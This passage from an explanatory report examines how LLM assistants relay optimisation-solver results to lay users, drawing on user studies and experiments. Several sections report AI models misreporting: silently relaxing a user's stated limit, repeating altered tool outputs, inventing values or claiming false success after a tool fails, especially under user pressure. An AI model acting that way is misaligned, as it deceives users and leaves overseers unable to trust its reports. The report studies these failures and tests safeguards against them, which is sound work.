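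The itinerary closest to the draft isn't necessarily the best trip for the traveller. If the language model leaves out something the traveller would have loved, the optimiser is unlikely to add it. The search also stops when no further exchange helps, so the result may not be the closest workable itinerary.

Zhai and Awasthi don't describe what users are told about substitutions. Someone who sees only the final itinerary can't tell whether an activity was in the draft or replaced a place that has closed down. This matters most if the traveller asked for that place by name, because an unexplained replacement would be a silent relaxation. The assistant could explain a change in one sentence, such as "The science museum would have been closed when you got there, so I moved it to the first day."

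### When the tool's output is wrong

An assistant can also receive a wrong result from its tools. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered tool results before passing them to 14 language models. In the test most similar to using an optimiser, the models used a program to solve 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the program's output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

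The models gave the false result as their answer 35.5% of the time on average, from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. The average was 33.5% on problems they had solved correctly without the program. With false web search results, the average was 68.0%.

Across the search and arithmetic tests, the models included a warning in only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false result. Yet when two Qwen models repeated a false arithmetic result, their written reasoning had mentioned a conflict at least 87.9% of the time. Telling six of the models to verify conflicting results with more tool calls reduced the share of false arithmetic answers from 40.2% to 30.4% and hardly affected accuracy when the program was right.

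A solver's false result could be harder to spot than a wrong sum. If faulty software changed the car's £6.40 to £7.04, the assistant could find the error by adding up 28 kWh at 10p and 12 kWh at 30p. To check that no cheaper plan exists, it would need a proof or another run of the solver. Yang and colleagues altered the results on purpose, so their figures don't show how often such errors occur in practice.

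A tool can also work correctly but describe its result badly. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a search assistant for a historical archive. Its tools had formatters, code that turns an internal result into text for the language model. One formatter wrote "Found 20 document(s)" for a year with 4,772 matching documents, because the tool fetched at most 20. The assistant received no information about the rest.

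Jeffries gave three current models the same results in either the faulty wording or a clearer one, and counted the answers that made unsupported claims. The last column below lists similar faults that an optimiser's formatter could have, though Jeffries did not test them.

| What the faulty wording obscured | Unsupported claims, faulty wording | Unsupported claims, clear wording | Similar fault with an optimiser |
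|---|---|---|---|
| How much the tool had searched | 100% | 8% | "No plan found", without the time limit that ended the search |
| How many results existed | 62% | 0% | "Found 3 plans", from a tool that returns at most three |
| Which values were estimates | 100% | 20% | A price forecast that looks like a fixed tariff |
| What an identifier referred to | 100% | 94% | "12", which could be an order or a van |

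The CVXR package had this kind of fault when it returned "unbounded" after a time-out. Clear wording helped with the first three types but hardly at all with identifiers, even when a label showed what the number referred to. Jeffries suggests that software should enforce the difference, for example by rejecting a van number where the assistant needs an order number.

The faulty wording also misled language models that checked the answers. For the first three types, Jeffries wrote 30 false answers and asked three models whether the tool's output supported each one. The models accepted the answers in all 90 judgements with the faulty wording and rejected them in all 90 with the clear wording. In another test, on false answers written by the assistants, the checkers rejected every one only when they were given the missing facts and asked whether the answer was correct, not just supported.

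Jeffries chose cases with known faults, and each assistant received only one tool result, so the percentages don't show how common such errors are. The clear wording also included instructions for handling some of the information, which may account for part of the improvement. Still, a checker that compares an assistant's report only with the tool's output can't detect that a fact is missing from both.

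### What reading the formulation back can catch

An assistant can reduce the risk of answering the wrong question by telling the user how it has formulated the request. For the car, it could say, "I've assumed you'll pay at most £5 and need the full 40 kWh." The owner can then correct either assumption in a few words.

This works well for things the user knows about, such as amounts, times and how strict a limit is. A manager who wanted at least ten chairs from a supplier would probably notice if the assistant wrote "at least ten orders" instead. A householder might notice a maximum temperature of 18.5 degrees. A missing wish is harder to spot, so the assistant should also list anything it couldn't include, such as the early lunch.

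Other mistakes in the formulation are hidden when the assistant puts it into ordinary language. *VeriSimpl* (2026) points out that a wrong formulation can look very similar to the right one. In the stock problem, "running short incurs a penalty" would sound right even if the formulation had reversed shortage and surplus. A short summary of the network problem would not show that some links had the wrong capacity in one direction. The language model may also make a mistake in the paraphrase.

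The summary should come from the formulation that the solver will run. If the owner gives a budget of £7 and the assistant enters it as 7p, a summary based on the conversation would repeat "£7" and hide the error. A summary based on the formulation would show 7p, provided the formulation stores the unit with the number.

Users also can't correct an assumption they never hear about. In three of the benchmark problems that Wu and colleagues reviewed, the formulation assumed that every unit was off at the start, which affected the startup costs. Nothing in the problems supported this assumption, and the repair process didn't remove it. A summary that covered only what the user had said would leave it out.

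*Opt-Verifier* (2026) uses a language model for this check. It interprets the formulation and its solution and compares them with the original problem. This can find mismatches with the text, but if the text is ambiguous, only the user can say what they meant. *Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025), a review of the field, notes that checking an optimisation model usually involves repeated review by domain experts. A household has no such expert, and few people would read a full list of variables and constraints.

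The solver can help the assistant choose which assumptions to mention. The car problem has no plan if £5 is a hard limit but has one for £6.40 if the limit is soft, so the owner needs to know how the assistant interpreted "about". Raising the limit on expensive electricity from 42 to 49 kWh doesn't change the lowest cost, so the assistant can leave that limit out tonight. However, this method tests only the alternatives the assistant tries, so it won't reveal a requirement the assistant has overlooked.

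## Do lay users understand the reports and choose better?

Even an accurate report may not help the person who reads it. Researchers have four ways to test whether a report helps, and good results on one don't guarantee good results on the others.

| Outcome | How to test it with the car's owner |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ask whether the reply was clear and helpful. |
| Understanding | Ask whether £6 would pay for a full charge. (It wouldn't.) |
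| Quality of the decision | Check whether the owner ends up with the charge and the bill that suit them best. |
| Noticing a wrong report | Tell the owner only that the car "will charge overnight for £5.00", and see whether they ask how full the battery will be. |

Most studies of assistants that use solvers have measured satisfaction, and some have also measured the quality of the decision. They provide very little evidence on whether users understand the reports or notice errors.

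### Planning a family's day

In the largest of these studies, Fouilhé and colleagues asked 131 lay people to plan a day for a parent and two children. Participants chose from 19 activities, such as homework, tennis training and a drink with friends, each worth one to three points. The family had limited time and only one driver, so the activities formed 224 minimal conflicts, with 313 minimal correction sets. Participants had 15 minutes to find the combination worth the most points, and could earn a bonus of up to £5 depending on their score.

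In each round, participants chose some activities, a planning program checked whether they fitted together, and participants could ask about the result. A group of 65 picked questions from a fixed list and got answers from simple templates. The other 66 could type their own questions. GPT-4.1-mini translated each question for the program and put the program's answer into words.

| | Conversation | Templates |
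|---|---|---|
| Average score (maximum 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum | 15.2% (10 of 66) | 13.8% (9 of 65) |
| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant. Individual scores varied so much that the true effect of conversation could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 1.8. This rules out a large benefit on this task but not a modest one.

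Even so, the conversation group rated the explanations significantly higher for helping them improve their plans and for making the task easier. A developer who looked only at these ratings would wrongly conclude that conversation had led to clearly better plans.

The wording may have made little difference because both groups could get the same facts and still had to do the hardest part themselves, which was deciding what to give up. Neither the planning program nor the language model had the point values of the activities. To reach 27 points, participants had to give up six activities worth 10 points in total, including the drink with friends, which was worth the maximum of three. A program with the point values could have compared the 313 correction sets and picked the one that lost the fewest points. Real parents don't assign a score to each activity, but an assistant that learned roughly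 what mattered to them might improve their choices more than better explanations would.

Every group in the study received explanations, because earlier research had found that explaining conflicts worked better than not doing so. The result therefore doesn't suggest that explanations are useless. It also comes from a single planning problem, and participants chose from a ready-made list of activities, so the study didn't test whether the assistant could formulate a request correctly.

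### Who asks more questions

The conversation group asked half as many questions but got more information from them. One typed question could cover every activity not yet in the plan, so their average of 11.4 questions led to an average of 41.7 queries to the program.

Lay users in a pilot study often struggled to think of questions, so Fouilhé and colleagues had a language model suggest one to three at each step. In the conversation group, 61.7% of questions came from these suggestions. The choice of suggestions is therefore important, because an owner who sees "How much more would I have to pay?" may never ask what £5 would buy.

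The researchers checked 100 of the typed or selected questions by hand and found that the language model had correctly identified both the type of question and the activities in 91 of them. Most of the mistakes led it to ask for needless clarification, or to treat a new question as a follow-up and answer without consulting the program. The second kind is more worrying because the reply may not be based on any calculation. The researchers didn't measure whether the explanations were correct, so it is unclear whether incorrect explanations led any participants to choose badly.

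Participants who asked more questions tended to score higher in the conversation group (correlation 0.33), but the relationship was not significant in the template group. Fouilhé and colleagues see this as a sign that the conversational interface helps people who use it actively.

Asking more questions may improve plans, but participants decided for themselves how many to ask. Those who cared about the bonus or took longer to give up would probably have asked more questions and also tried harder in other ways. The relationship was weaker, at 0.25, when the researchers counted questions per step, which partly allows for how long people kept trying but not for how carefully they thought. The analysis also left out people who never used the explanations. The two groups' questions aren't directly comparable, since participants using templates had to ask about each unmet activity separately. To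 find out whether questions improve plans, researchers could encourage a randomly chosen half of the participants to ask more.

### When no meeting time suits everyone

Lawless and colleagues studied what people want to know when a request can't be met in full. Their meeting scheduler, MeetMate, gives every preference a priority, always returns the best compromise and never reports that a request is infeasible. A language model adds a sentence on the advantages and drawbacks of each suggested time, for example that it is before 11 am on Tuesday but one person can't attend.

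The researchers began with a diary study in which 64 employees of a large technology company recorded how they scheduled 114 meetings. Their first requests left out the meeting's length 57% of the time and the period in which it should happen 28% of the time. Just over half of the preferences they added later concerned the day or the time of day. Others depended on things that calendars rarely show, such as when a parent has to collect a child. Calendars alone may therefore not be enough to support an assistant's claim that "everyone is free at four".

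The researchers then used these preferences to test whether language models could turn them into code. In about 80% of cases, GPT-4, now a very old model, correctly judged whether the system had the information to handle a preference. When its code ran, 95.8% of the meeting times it accepted met the preference, and it accepted 94.0% of the times that met it. These are good results for one preference, but a meeting often involves several, and one badly coded preference can produce the wrong suggestion.

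Finally, ten people from the diary study each spent an hour using MeetMate, running on an even older model, for deliberately difficult tasks. The researchers didn't report a success rate because they wanted to learn about people's reactions. Participants liked stating preferences in their own words, and most preferred to see several suggestions. They were less happy with what MeetMate told them about preferences it hadn't met.

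| What happened | What some participants wanted |
|---|---|
| The suggested time didn't suit everyone | To know who couldn't attend |
| MeetMate left a preference unmet | To know why, or to hear a question about whether they could be flexible |
| It suggested the same time again | A plain statement that this was the only option |
| It didn't act on a request | To know whether it had misunderstood or couldn't do it |
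| It suggested several times | To know how the times differed and which preference each one favoured |

Repeating a suggestion is correct if no better time exists, but it can look like a mistake. When MeetMate did this, one participant wondered whether it had forgotten the request, and another reworded a request in case the first wording had been the problem. MeetMate could have spared them the effort by using the solver's result to explain that no better time was available.

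### Planning a day in a new city

*LAPPI* describes a study in which 12 people each planned three sightseeing trips in cities they had never visited. For two of the trips, they used two versions of an assistant that suggested sights, estimated how much they would enjoy each one and how long they would stay, and passed these estimates to a solver. One version used a single language model and the other used two. For the third trip, participants used Google Maps, web search and ChatGPT. Each trip had to last between seven and ten hours.

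Participants rated both versions of the assistant as more efficient and easier to use than the ordinary tools, and they were more confident that the resulting plan was good. But they didn't rate the final plan as a significantly better match for their preferences, or the planning as more enjoyable. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a small improvement.

All 24 plans made with the assistant met the time limit, compared with eight of the 12 made with ordinary tools, even though participants using those tools had a spreadsheet that added up their time. This is the clearest improvement in any of the three studies, and it comes from the solver, which treated the limit as a hard constraint. However, the plans relied on GPT-4's estimates of visit lengths, so the traveller could still be late if a museum takes an hour longer than estimated.

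The assistant didn't explain why it had left some sights out, and one participant wanted to know. The study didn't test whether participants understood the plans or would notice a wrong one.

### Do people prefer short explanations?

Developers often assume that lay users want short explanations, and the evidence mostly supports this. Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in *Why Couldn't You do that?* with a written dialogue between two people, Alice and Bob. Bob proposes a way to deliver a package, Alice asks for a different kind of plan, and Bob has to explain why no such plan exists.

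In the first test, participants could choose an explanation that named a necessary step nobody could complete, one that also described a failed plan, or one that listed three failed plans. Of 39 participants, 94.8% chose one of the first two. In the second test, the third option described a single failed plan without mentioning the impossible step. About three-quarters of the 60 participants preferred an explanation that named the step, and 44% wanted the failed plan as well.

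That last choice was the most popular in the second test and the longest of the three explanations. People seem to dislike lists of failures, but many will read a little more to get a reason and an example. For the car, the explanation might be "£5 won't buy 40 kWh on your tariff. If you fill the cheap hours first, the money runs out at about 35 kWh."

*Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) tested the effect of explanation length more directly, using problems in which several programs coordinate their decisions. When two explanations differed only slightly in length, 64.1% of participants found the shorter one easier to understand, compared with 81.0% when the difference was larger.

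In both studies, participants reported which explanation they preferred or found easier. Neither result shows that they understood the shorter explanation better. A short explanation can feel clear because it leaves out a difficult but necessary reason.

Users may recognise a clear explanation without being able to check it. In *Explaining Preference-driven Schedules* (2022), people explained in their own words why a schedule didn't meet someone's preference. None of their explanations met the researchers' formal standards for being complete, sound or optimal. Those standards are strict, but the result suggests that users would find it hard to spot a missing reason by working out the explanation themselves.

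Researchers could test understanding better by asking participants what would happen if a requirement changed. Nguyen and colleagues did something similar with their assistant for predictive models, but the planning, meeting and sightseeing studies included no such test.

### Noticing a wrong report

No published experiment appears to have planted wrong reports in an assistant that relays a solver's results and counted how many users noticed. The nearest evidence comes from accidents in the MeetMate sessions. In one, a participant wanted a meeting within 24 hours, but the language model reversed the condition. The participant didn't suspect a mistake and assumed MeetMate was counting the 24 hours differently. Three of the ten participants missed explanations on the screen. MeetMate's language models made 14 errors during the study, and users couldn't see the code or the list of constraints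 that would have helped them find the cause.

Lay users may also struggle to judge plans written by language models. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, having the model refine its plan tended to increase people's trust but didn't make them better at judging whether the plan was right. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) asked people to correct an assistant's plans for everyday tasks before it carried them out, and some participants missed the flaws.

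More researchers have studied the general question of whether explanations help people spot wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. This put the graduates in a similar position to a user who can't check a solver. There were five groups of 25 people, who earned a bonus for judging the answers correctly.

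| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and written reasoning persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The figures support this only weakly. Seeing the full reasoning hardly changed how often people accepted wrong answers, and it led to as many correct judgements overall as seeing both sides. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% could easily be due to chance.

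In every group, participants accepted about half of the wrong answers they couldn't check. The results also show again that ratings can mislead. Participants who saw explanations arguing only that the answer was right were the most likely to call them helpful, but they also accepted the most wrong answers.

Other experiments give conflicting results on whether explanations make this problem worse. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. But in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the US law-school admission test, people recovered from 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers when they saw its explanations and from 27.5% when they saw only the answers. With explanations, they also agreed with more of its right answers.

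The results may be opposite because participants had different information to check the explanations against. A law-school reasoning question contains nearly everything a reader needs, so the reader can spot a mistake in the explanation. An explanation of a physics problem is much less useful to someone who doesn't know the physics. A fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) fits this account. Participants could open two passages of evidence, and explanations didn't make them rely more on wrong verdicts. Many used the passages to identify explanations that were persuasive but misleading.

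The length of an explanation might matter too, although the evidence is thin. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 professionals judge 15 pieces of AI reasoning, seven of which ended in a wrong conclusion. Participants correctly rejected an estimated 54% of the wrong ones of medium length, compared with 25% of the short ones and 31% of the long ones. There were only two or three wrong ones per length on average, so some may have been easier to spot. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the short explanations people prefer also help them find mistakes.

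The researchers planted errors in that study by changing only the conclusion, so that it no longer matched the reasoning. Even with medium-length explanations, people overlooked nearly half of them. This is relevant to optimisation assistants because Claude and Gemini made a similar mistake with the 06:30 deadline in the home-energy study.

How people use an assistant may also affect what they notice. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people completed tasks with a chatbot that had been given plausible false information. Those who were misled least tended to read the task carefully at the start and work more independently after checking the chatbot's replies, while those who were misled most kept returning to its replies. But in the family-planning study, people who consulted the assistant more did better. Both results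 are correlations, but consulting an assistant often could well help when its answers are right and do harm when they are wrong.

Warning people about a model's weaknesses may not be enough. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) found that teaching users where a model tends to fail helped them predict its errors, but did not improve their accuracy when they worked with the model.

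If people need something to check a report against, the owner of the car would notice some wrong reports more easily than others. A reply that gives the budget as £7 instead of £5 contradicts something the owner knows. If a reply lists 28 kWh at 10p and 12 kWh at 30p but gives a total of £4.90, the owner can redo the sum. The owner has nothing similar to check when a wrong report says only "Your car will charge overnight for £5.00" or "That isn't possible".

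## What should be shown exactly, and which safeguards work?

If the car's owner could see what the solver returned, they could check the assistant's reply against it. For the impossible request, they would see the status "infeasible" and three constraints that can't all be met: x + y ≥ 40, x ≤ 28 and 10x + 30y ≤ 500. These constraints are exact, but most owners couldn't work out from them that £5 buys 35.3 kWh, or even which number is their budget.

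Lay users therefore need a translation, and a language model can do more of it than a simple program. It can combine three constraints into one reason ("On your tariff, £5 won't buy 40 kWh"), leave out what the owner already knows and answer a follow-up question. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* cites an argument from social-science research that explanations help people most when they show why one thing happened rather than another. A table of values doesn't show this. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, users answered far more questions correctly with a conversational assistant than with one that gave fixed replies. In the family-planning study, however, people who read template answers made equally good plans.

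A developer can let a language model word some parts of a reply while ordinary code controls the rest, which is an option between raw output and free conversation.

### Five designs

| Design | Errors it prevents | Errors it leaves | Cost in readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's result beside the chat | None in the chat itself, but the user can spot a contradiction | Mistakes in the formulation, and false replies the user doesn't check | High for raw output, low for a short card in everyday words |
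| Numbers inserted by code | Miscopied or invented figures, slips in unit conversion | Wrong figure in the wrong place, reversed directions, omissions, false claims without numbers | Very low |
| Fixed templates | Invented values and reasons, dropped reasons | Mistakes in the template, questions nobody foresaw | Stiff, repetitive text that leaves the reader to connect the facts |
| Free wording with a second check | Whatever the check covers | Whatever the check misses | Very low, but replies take longer |
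| Unchecked free wording | None | All of them | None, though smooth text can still confuse |

None of the five safeguards corrects a faulty formulation. If the assistant has entered £7 as 7p, a template will still report the wrong verdict. Users can spot the mistake if the display includes the budget that the solver used.

A card beside the chat might show "Full charge: £6.40. Your limit: £5.00. Not possible." Code should fill in the card from the solver's result, because a language model that misread the result would put the same mistake in both the card and its reply. The card helps only people who look at it, and three of the ten participants in the MeetMate study missed explanations that were on their screens. No published experiment appears to have tested whether such a card helps lay users catch a false reply.

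*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) describes a method in which the language model writes the name of a data field wherever a value belongs, and a program replaces each name with the value. In the paper's example, the field "visitor.city" becomes "Portland". For the car, the model could write "A full charge costs [full_charge_cost], which is [extra_budget] over your limit", and the program would fill in £6.40 and £1.40. The model can also specify a simple calculation, such as the sum of two fields, and anyone checking the text can trace the result back to the original values. The method needs roughly twice as many tokens, the fragments of text that many providers charge for.

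Inserting numbers from fields fixes a fairly small part of the problem, because language models already copy values more reliably than they describe directions or rankings. The model can also still write false sentences that use no fields. A developer could reject every digit that didn't come from a field, but that check would miss a false claim such as "a full charge would cost nearly double your budget", which contains no digits. Storing the unit with each value helps the owner notice when the model has picked the wrong field, because the sentence would then read "you would need to pay 4.67 kWh more".

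Templates control the words as well as the numbers. The degree planner in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* has eight, one for each type of constraint, such as "Subject u is compulsory". An expert writes them once for each application and can test them before anyone uses the system, but a mistake in a template appears in every reply that uses it. The prerequisite template states that one subject must come before another, but some subjects in that degree accept either of two earlier ones. For those subjects, the sentence is true only if the program writes "A or B" in the slot for the earlier subject.

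For the car, templates would produce "The car needs at least 40 kWh. The cheap hours supply at most 28 kWh. The bill must not exceed £5." Each sentence is correct, but the owner still has to work out why the three conflict. The degree planner avoids this problem by passing its template sentences, and the links between them, to a language model, but that brings back the risk of a wrong or missing reason.

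If the language model writes freely, a second step can compare its text with the solver's result. An ordinary program can check that every figure in the reply appears in the result, which would catch the invented price of £4.90. It would still accept "28 kWh will cost you £6.40", because both figures appear in the result even though the reply connects them wrongly. A second language model can check the meaning, but such judges did only modestly better than guessing in Advani's tests, and Jeffries found that they are reliable only when given all the relevant facts.

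### When a tool returns nothing usable

Two experiments from September 2026 looked at what language models tell users after a tool fails, and tested safeguards that work through the models' instructions.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* used 16 invented information systems, including a bank, an airline and a warehouse. Each of the 1,024 requests asked for an exact value, such as an account balance, that the model could get only from a tool. The model had to call the tool, but the tool never returned anything usable, even after retries.

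A reply counted as honest if it withheld the value and gave the failed result as the reason. It counted as dishonest if it presented a value without a warning, or withheld it for a false reason, such as "I am not able to access account balances". The main results cover the 688 requests for which the tool should have had the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, was prompted to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Of its 688 replies, 97 (14.1%) were dishonest, and all but one of these presented a value without a warning.

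| What the tool returned | How the tool marked it | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| A server error or a time-out | Error | 0.0% |
| Text cut off before the value | Success | 3.5% |
| An empty result | Success | 8.1% |
| A response without the necessary field | Success | 14.0% |
| Out-of-date information or an unavailable value | Success | 18.6% |
| Garbled characters | Success | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | Success | 45.3% |

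When the tool reported an error, the model always passed this on. It went wrong when the tool reported success but returned a useless result, which the model had to recognise itself. The percentages include replies that repeated the useless content, such as a balance of "#Zx!!", as well as replies with an invented balance of $4,182.30. A customer would notice the garbled balance but not the invented one, so the percentages overstate how often a user would believe something false.

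The prompt made some difference. Without the instruction to rely on the tool, 10.2% of replies were dishonest. With the standard prompts from three agent frameworks (kits developers use to build assistants), the rates ranged from 12.1% to 24.7%. Two of those three tests followed a simpler procedure, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

The most effective remedy was a three-sentence addition to the prompt (the paper calls it a single sentence). It instructed the model to begin with a line marking the retrieval as "OK" or "FAILED", and listed the kinds of result that count as a failure. Dishonest replies fell from 97 to six (0.87%). Instructions to check the tool's output, without a status line, left the rate at 4.5% when they replaced the instruction to rely on the tool, and at 6.5% when they were added to it. The researchers' explanation is that a model needs a permitted alternative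 to answering.

The addition helped less with the standard framework prompts. Dishonest replies fell from 28.3% to 6.1% for one framework (on half of the domains), from 13.4% to 3.6% for another, and from 12.1% to 5.8% for the third.

Software can also read the status line. When the model wrote "FAILED", the rest of its reply was honest more than 99% of the time, but nearly half of the replies without the line contained fabrications. A developer could therefore hold back any reply that lacks it. Replies with the line can still be wrong, because in a few cases the model correctly wrote "FAILED" and then gave a false reason.

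A larger model from the same family sorted the replies, and the researchers checked only 30 of its labels against one person's. The drop from 97 to 6 is much too large for a few wrong labels to explain, but the exact percentages are less certain.

### When the user presses for an answer

A clear error message isn't always enough. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 invented tasks, each with an obvious failure: a web page that hadn't loaded, a missing attachment, a crashed program, a denied permission or out-of-date data. A fifth of the requests were neutral. The rest pressured the model by suggesting an expected answer, stressing urgency, demanding a choice between options, or encouraging it to conceal the failure.

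Every model answered each task twice under each of three policies, giving 3,600 replies. The ordinary policy asked for an accurate and helpful response. The transparency policy also prohibited unsupported claims and asked the model to admit the limitation and suggest a next step. The structured policy required four labelled fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. Human scorers then checked the replies for false success, meaning a claim to have done or verified something that the failure had made impossible.

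| False success | Ordinary policy | Transparency policy | Structured policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| All six | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

Made-up details, such as the contents of a file the model had never seen, followed the same pattern, appearing in 28.3% of replies under the ordinary policy, 14.3% under the transparency policy and 0.8% under the structured one. The share of useful replies rose from 74.9% to 89.2% and then to 98.8%, so the improvement didn't come from models refusing to help. Newer and larger models weren't more honest under the ordinary policy. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest rate of false success, and the small, old Llama 3.1 8B had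 the lowest.

Most of the false claims came from requests that pressed for an answer, which may be why these results seem to contradict the finding that a clear error message leads to honest replies. In the three models that Zhu and colleagues tested first, false success under the ordinary policy reached 85.0% when the user demanded a choice and was close to zero for neutral requests. Forced choices made up a fifth of the tasks but about three-fifths of the false successes. The tasks also differed between the types of request, so the pressure may not explain the whole difference.

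People put this kind of pressure on assistants without meaning any harm. If a solver runs out of time on a school timetable, the head teacher may well ask, "Can it be done, yes or no?", even though the solver's result supports neither answer.

The structured policy changed the wording of the instructions, the rules for deciding and the layout of the reply all at once, so it is unclear which change helped. Scorers could recognise the structured replies by their four fields and may have judged them more kindly, and the researchers didn't report how closely two scorers would agree.

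### An infeasible result is not a failed tool

Neither experiment involved an optimiser. A solver that returns "infeasible" has worked properly and produced a result the user needs to know, whereas a tool that times out has produced no result. Applying these findings to impossible requests is therefore an inference.

In the home-energy study, models had to work out that no charging window would fit, and some fabricated a schedule. It seems reasonable to infer that an explicit "infeasible" from a solver should make an honest reply easier, as an explicit error did for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the software around the solver has to pass that status on. If it returns "success" with an empty plan, the model receives something much like the empty results that led to dishonest replies 8.1% of the time.

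The status line would need different wording because it currently counts an empty result as a failure. An assistant might therefore mark an infeasible result as "FAILED" and tell the car's owner that it couldn't get an answer. The owner might then try again ten minutes later instead of deciding between a higher bill and a smaller charge. An optimisation assistant needs at least four values for the line: a plan exists, no plan exists, the search didn't determine whether one exists, and the tool failed. Code can set the value from the solver's status, so the language model doesn't have to choose it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* proposes a similar step for ordinary tools, in which software turns hidden failures into explicit ones, but leaves it for future work.

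Every tool call in both experiments failed, so the results can't show how often these instructions would make a model report a failure when the tool had worked. In an optimisation assistant, that mistake would hide a good plan from the user. Developers should test the instructions on possible requests as well as impossible ones.

### What a validator can and can't check

A deterministic validator is an ordinary program that applies fixed rules to a plan and always gives the same verdict on the same plan. Jonah and colleagues call for one that checks every schedule after the language model has committed it and before any appliance switches on. It should test whether each appliance:

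- runs for the right length of time
- finishes by its deadline and within the planning period
- fits the household's calendar
- keeps the total power under the cap
- appears in the schedule exactly once.

The last test would catch an assistant that confirms a dishwasher cycle without scheduling it. The researchers measured the failures that such a program should catch, but did not test the program itself. Their scheduling tool validated start times in some way but still let through schedules that missed a deadline or exceeded the power cap, so a validator needs to check every constraint.

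Suppose an assistant tells the car's owner that a full charge will cost £4.90, based on a plan that takes 28 kWh in the cheap hours and 7 kWh in the expensive ones. The validator adds the two amounts, gets 35 kWh and rejects the plan because it is 5 kWh short of a full charge. This check doesn't require a language model or any information about how the assistant arrived at the plan.

The same check can't show that a plan is the cheapest, which requires a proven bound, or that the formulation matches what the owner meant. If the 40 kWh requirement is missing from the formulation, a validator that takes its rules from the formulation will accept a plan for 35 kWh. The validator should take its rules from the owner's confirmed request wherever possible.

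Explanations are harder to check than plans. A plan is a list of values, and each constraint is a yes-or-no test on them. An explanation such as "You can't have a full charge because your budget is too low" is a claim about all possible plans, and a program can't test its wording directly. The assistant would first have to turn the reason into a list of constraints. A program could then use the solver to test whether those constraints form a minimal conflict.

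For the car, a reason that mentions only the 40 kWh and the £5 would fail this test, because a full charge costs £4 without the limit on cheap hours. Adding that limit to the reason would make it pass. But the test checks only the list, not the sentence written from it, so the language model could still wrongly say that the cheap hours raise the bill. Jonah and colleagues argue that the validator should check the schedule rather than the explanation, since a model can explain a deadline correctly and still produce a schedule that misses it.

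### What developers' own rules require

Some of the rules that developers publish for their models' behaviour apply to reports of a solver's result. OpenAI revised its rules on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*), and they now rest on five values. One is honesty and transparency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. For an optimisation assistant, that would cover whether it ran the solver and whether the search finished. Another value, human agency, involves strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, which supports letting the car's owner decide between a higher bill and a smaller charge.

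The revision may not change much in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practical effect. Citing Reuters, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully follow the new version.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models deals more directly with omission. It says that when Claude helps with a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. It criticises a model that "helps with a watered-down version of the task without telling the user why". An assistant does this when it silently relaxes a request and gives the owner 35.3 kWh instead of 40. The more general passages on honesty that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* rule out even white lies and say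 that honesty should work almost like an absolute rule.

Anthropic also limits what a business can make Claude do to its customers. A company may restrict the topics Claude discusses, but Claude should still be willing to tell users what it can't help with, and it shouldn't deceive them or withhold information in ways that damage their interests. An energy supplier that told Claude to present a £12.00 charging plan as the best one and not mention the £6.40 plan would probably be asking it to break this rule. The constitution also describes needless caveats and too many clarifying questions as faults, so a reply shouldn't list every assumption in the formulation either.

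Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation in September 2026. The 37-page draft should guide the development of its models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). It bars models from hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) adds that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Those rules govern the model's own conduct, but the same principle would stop an assistant from quietly dropping a budget limit to produce a plan.

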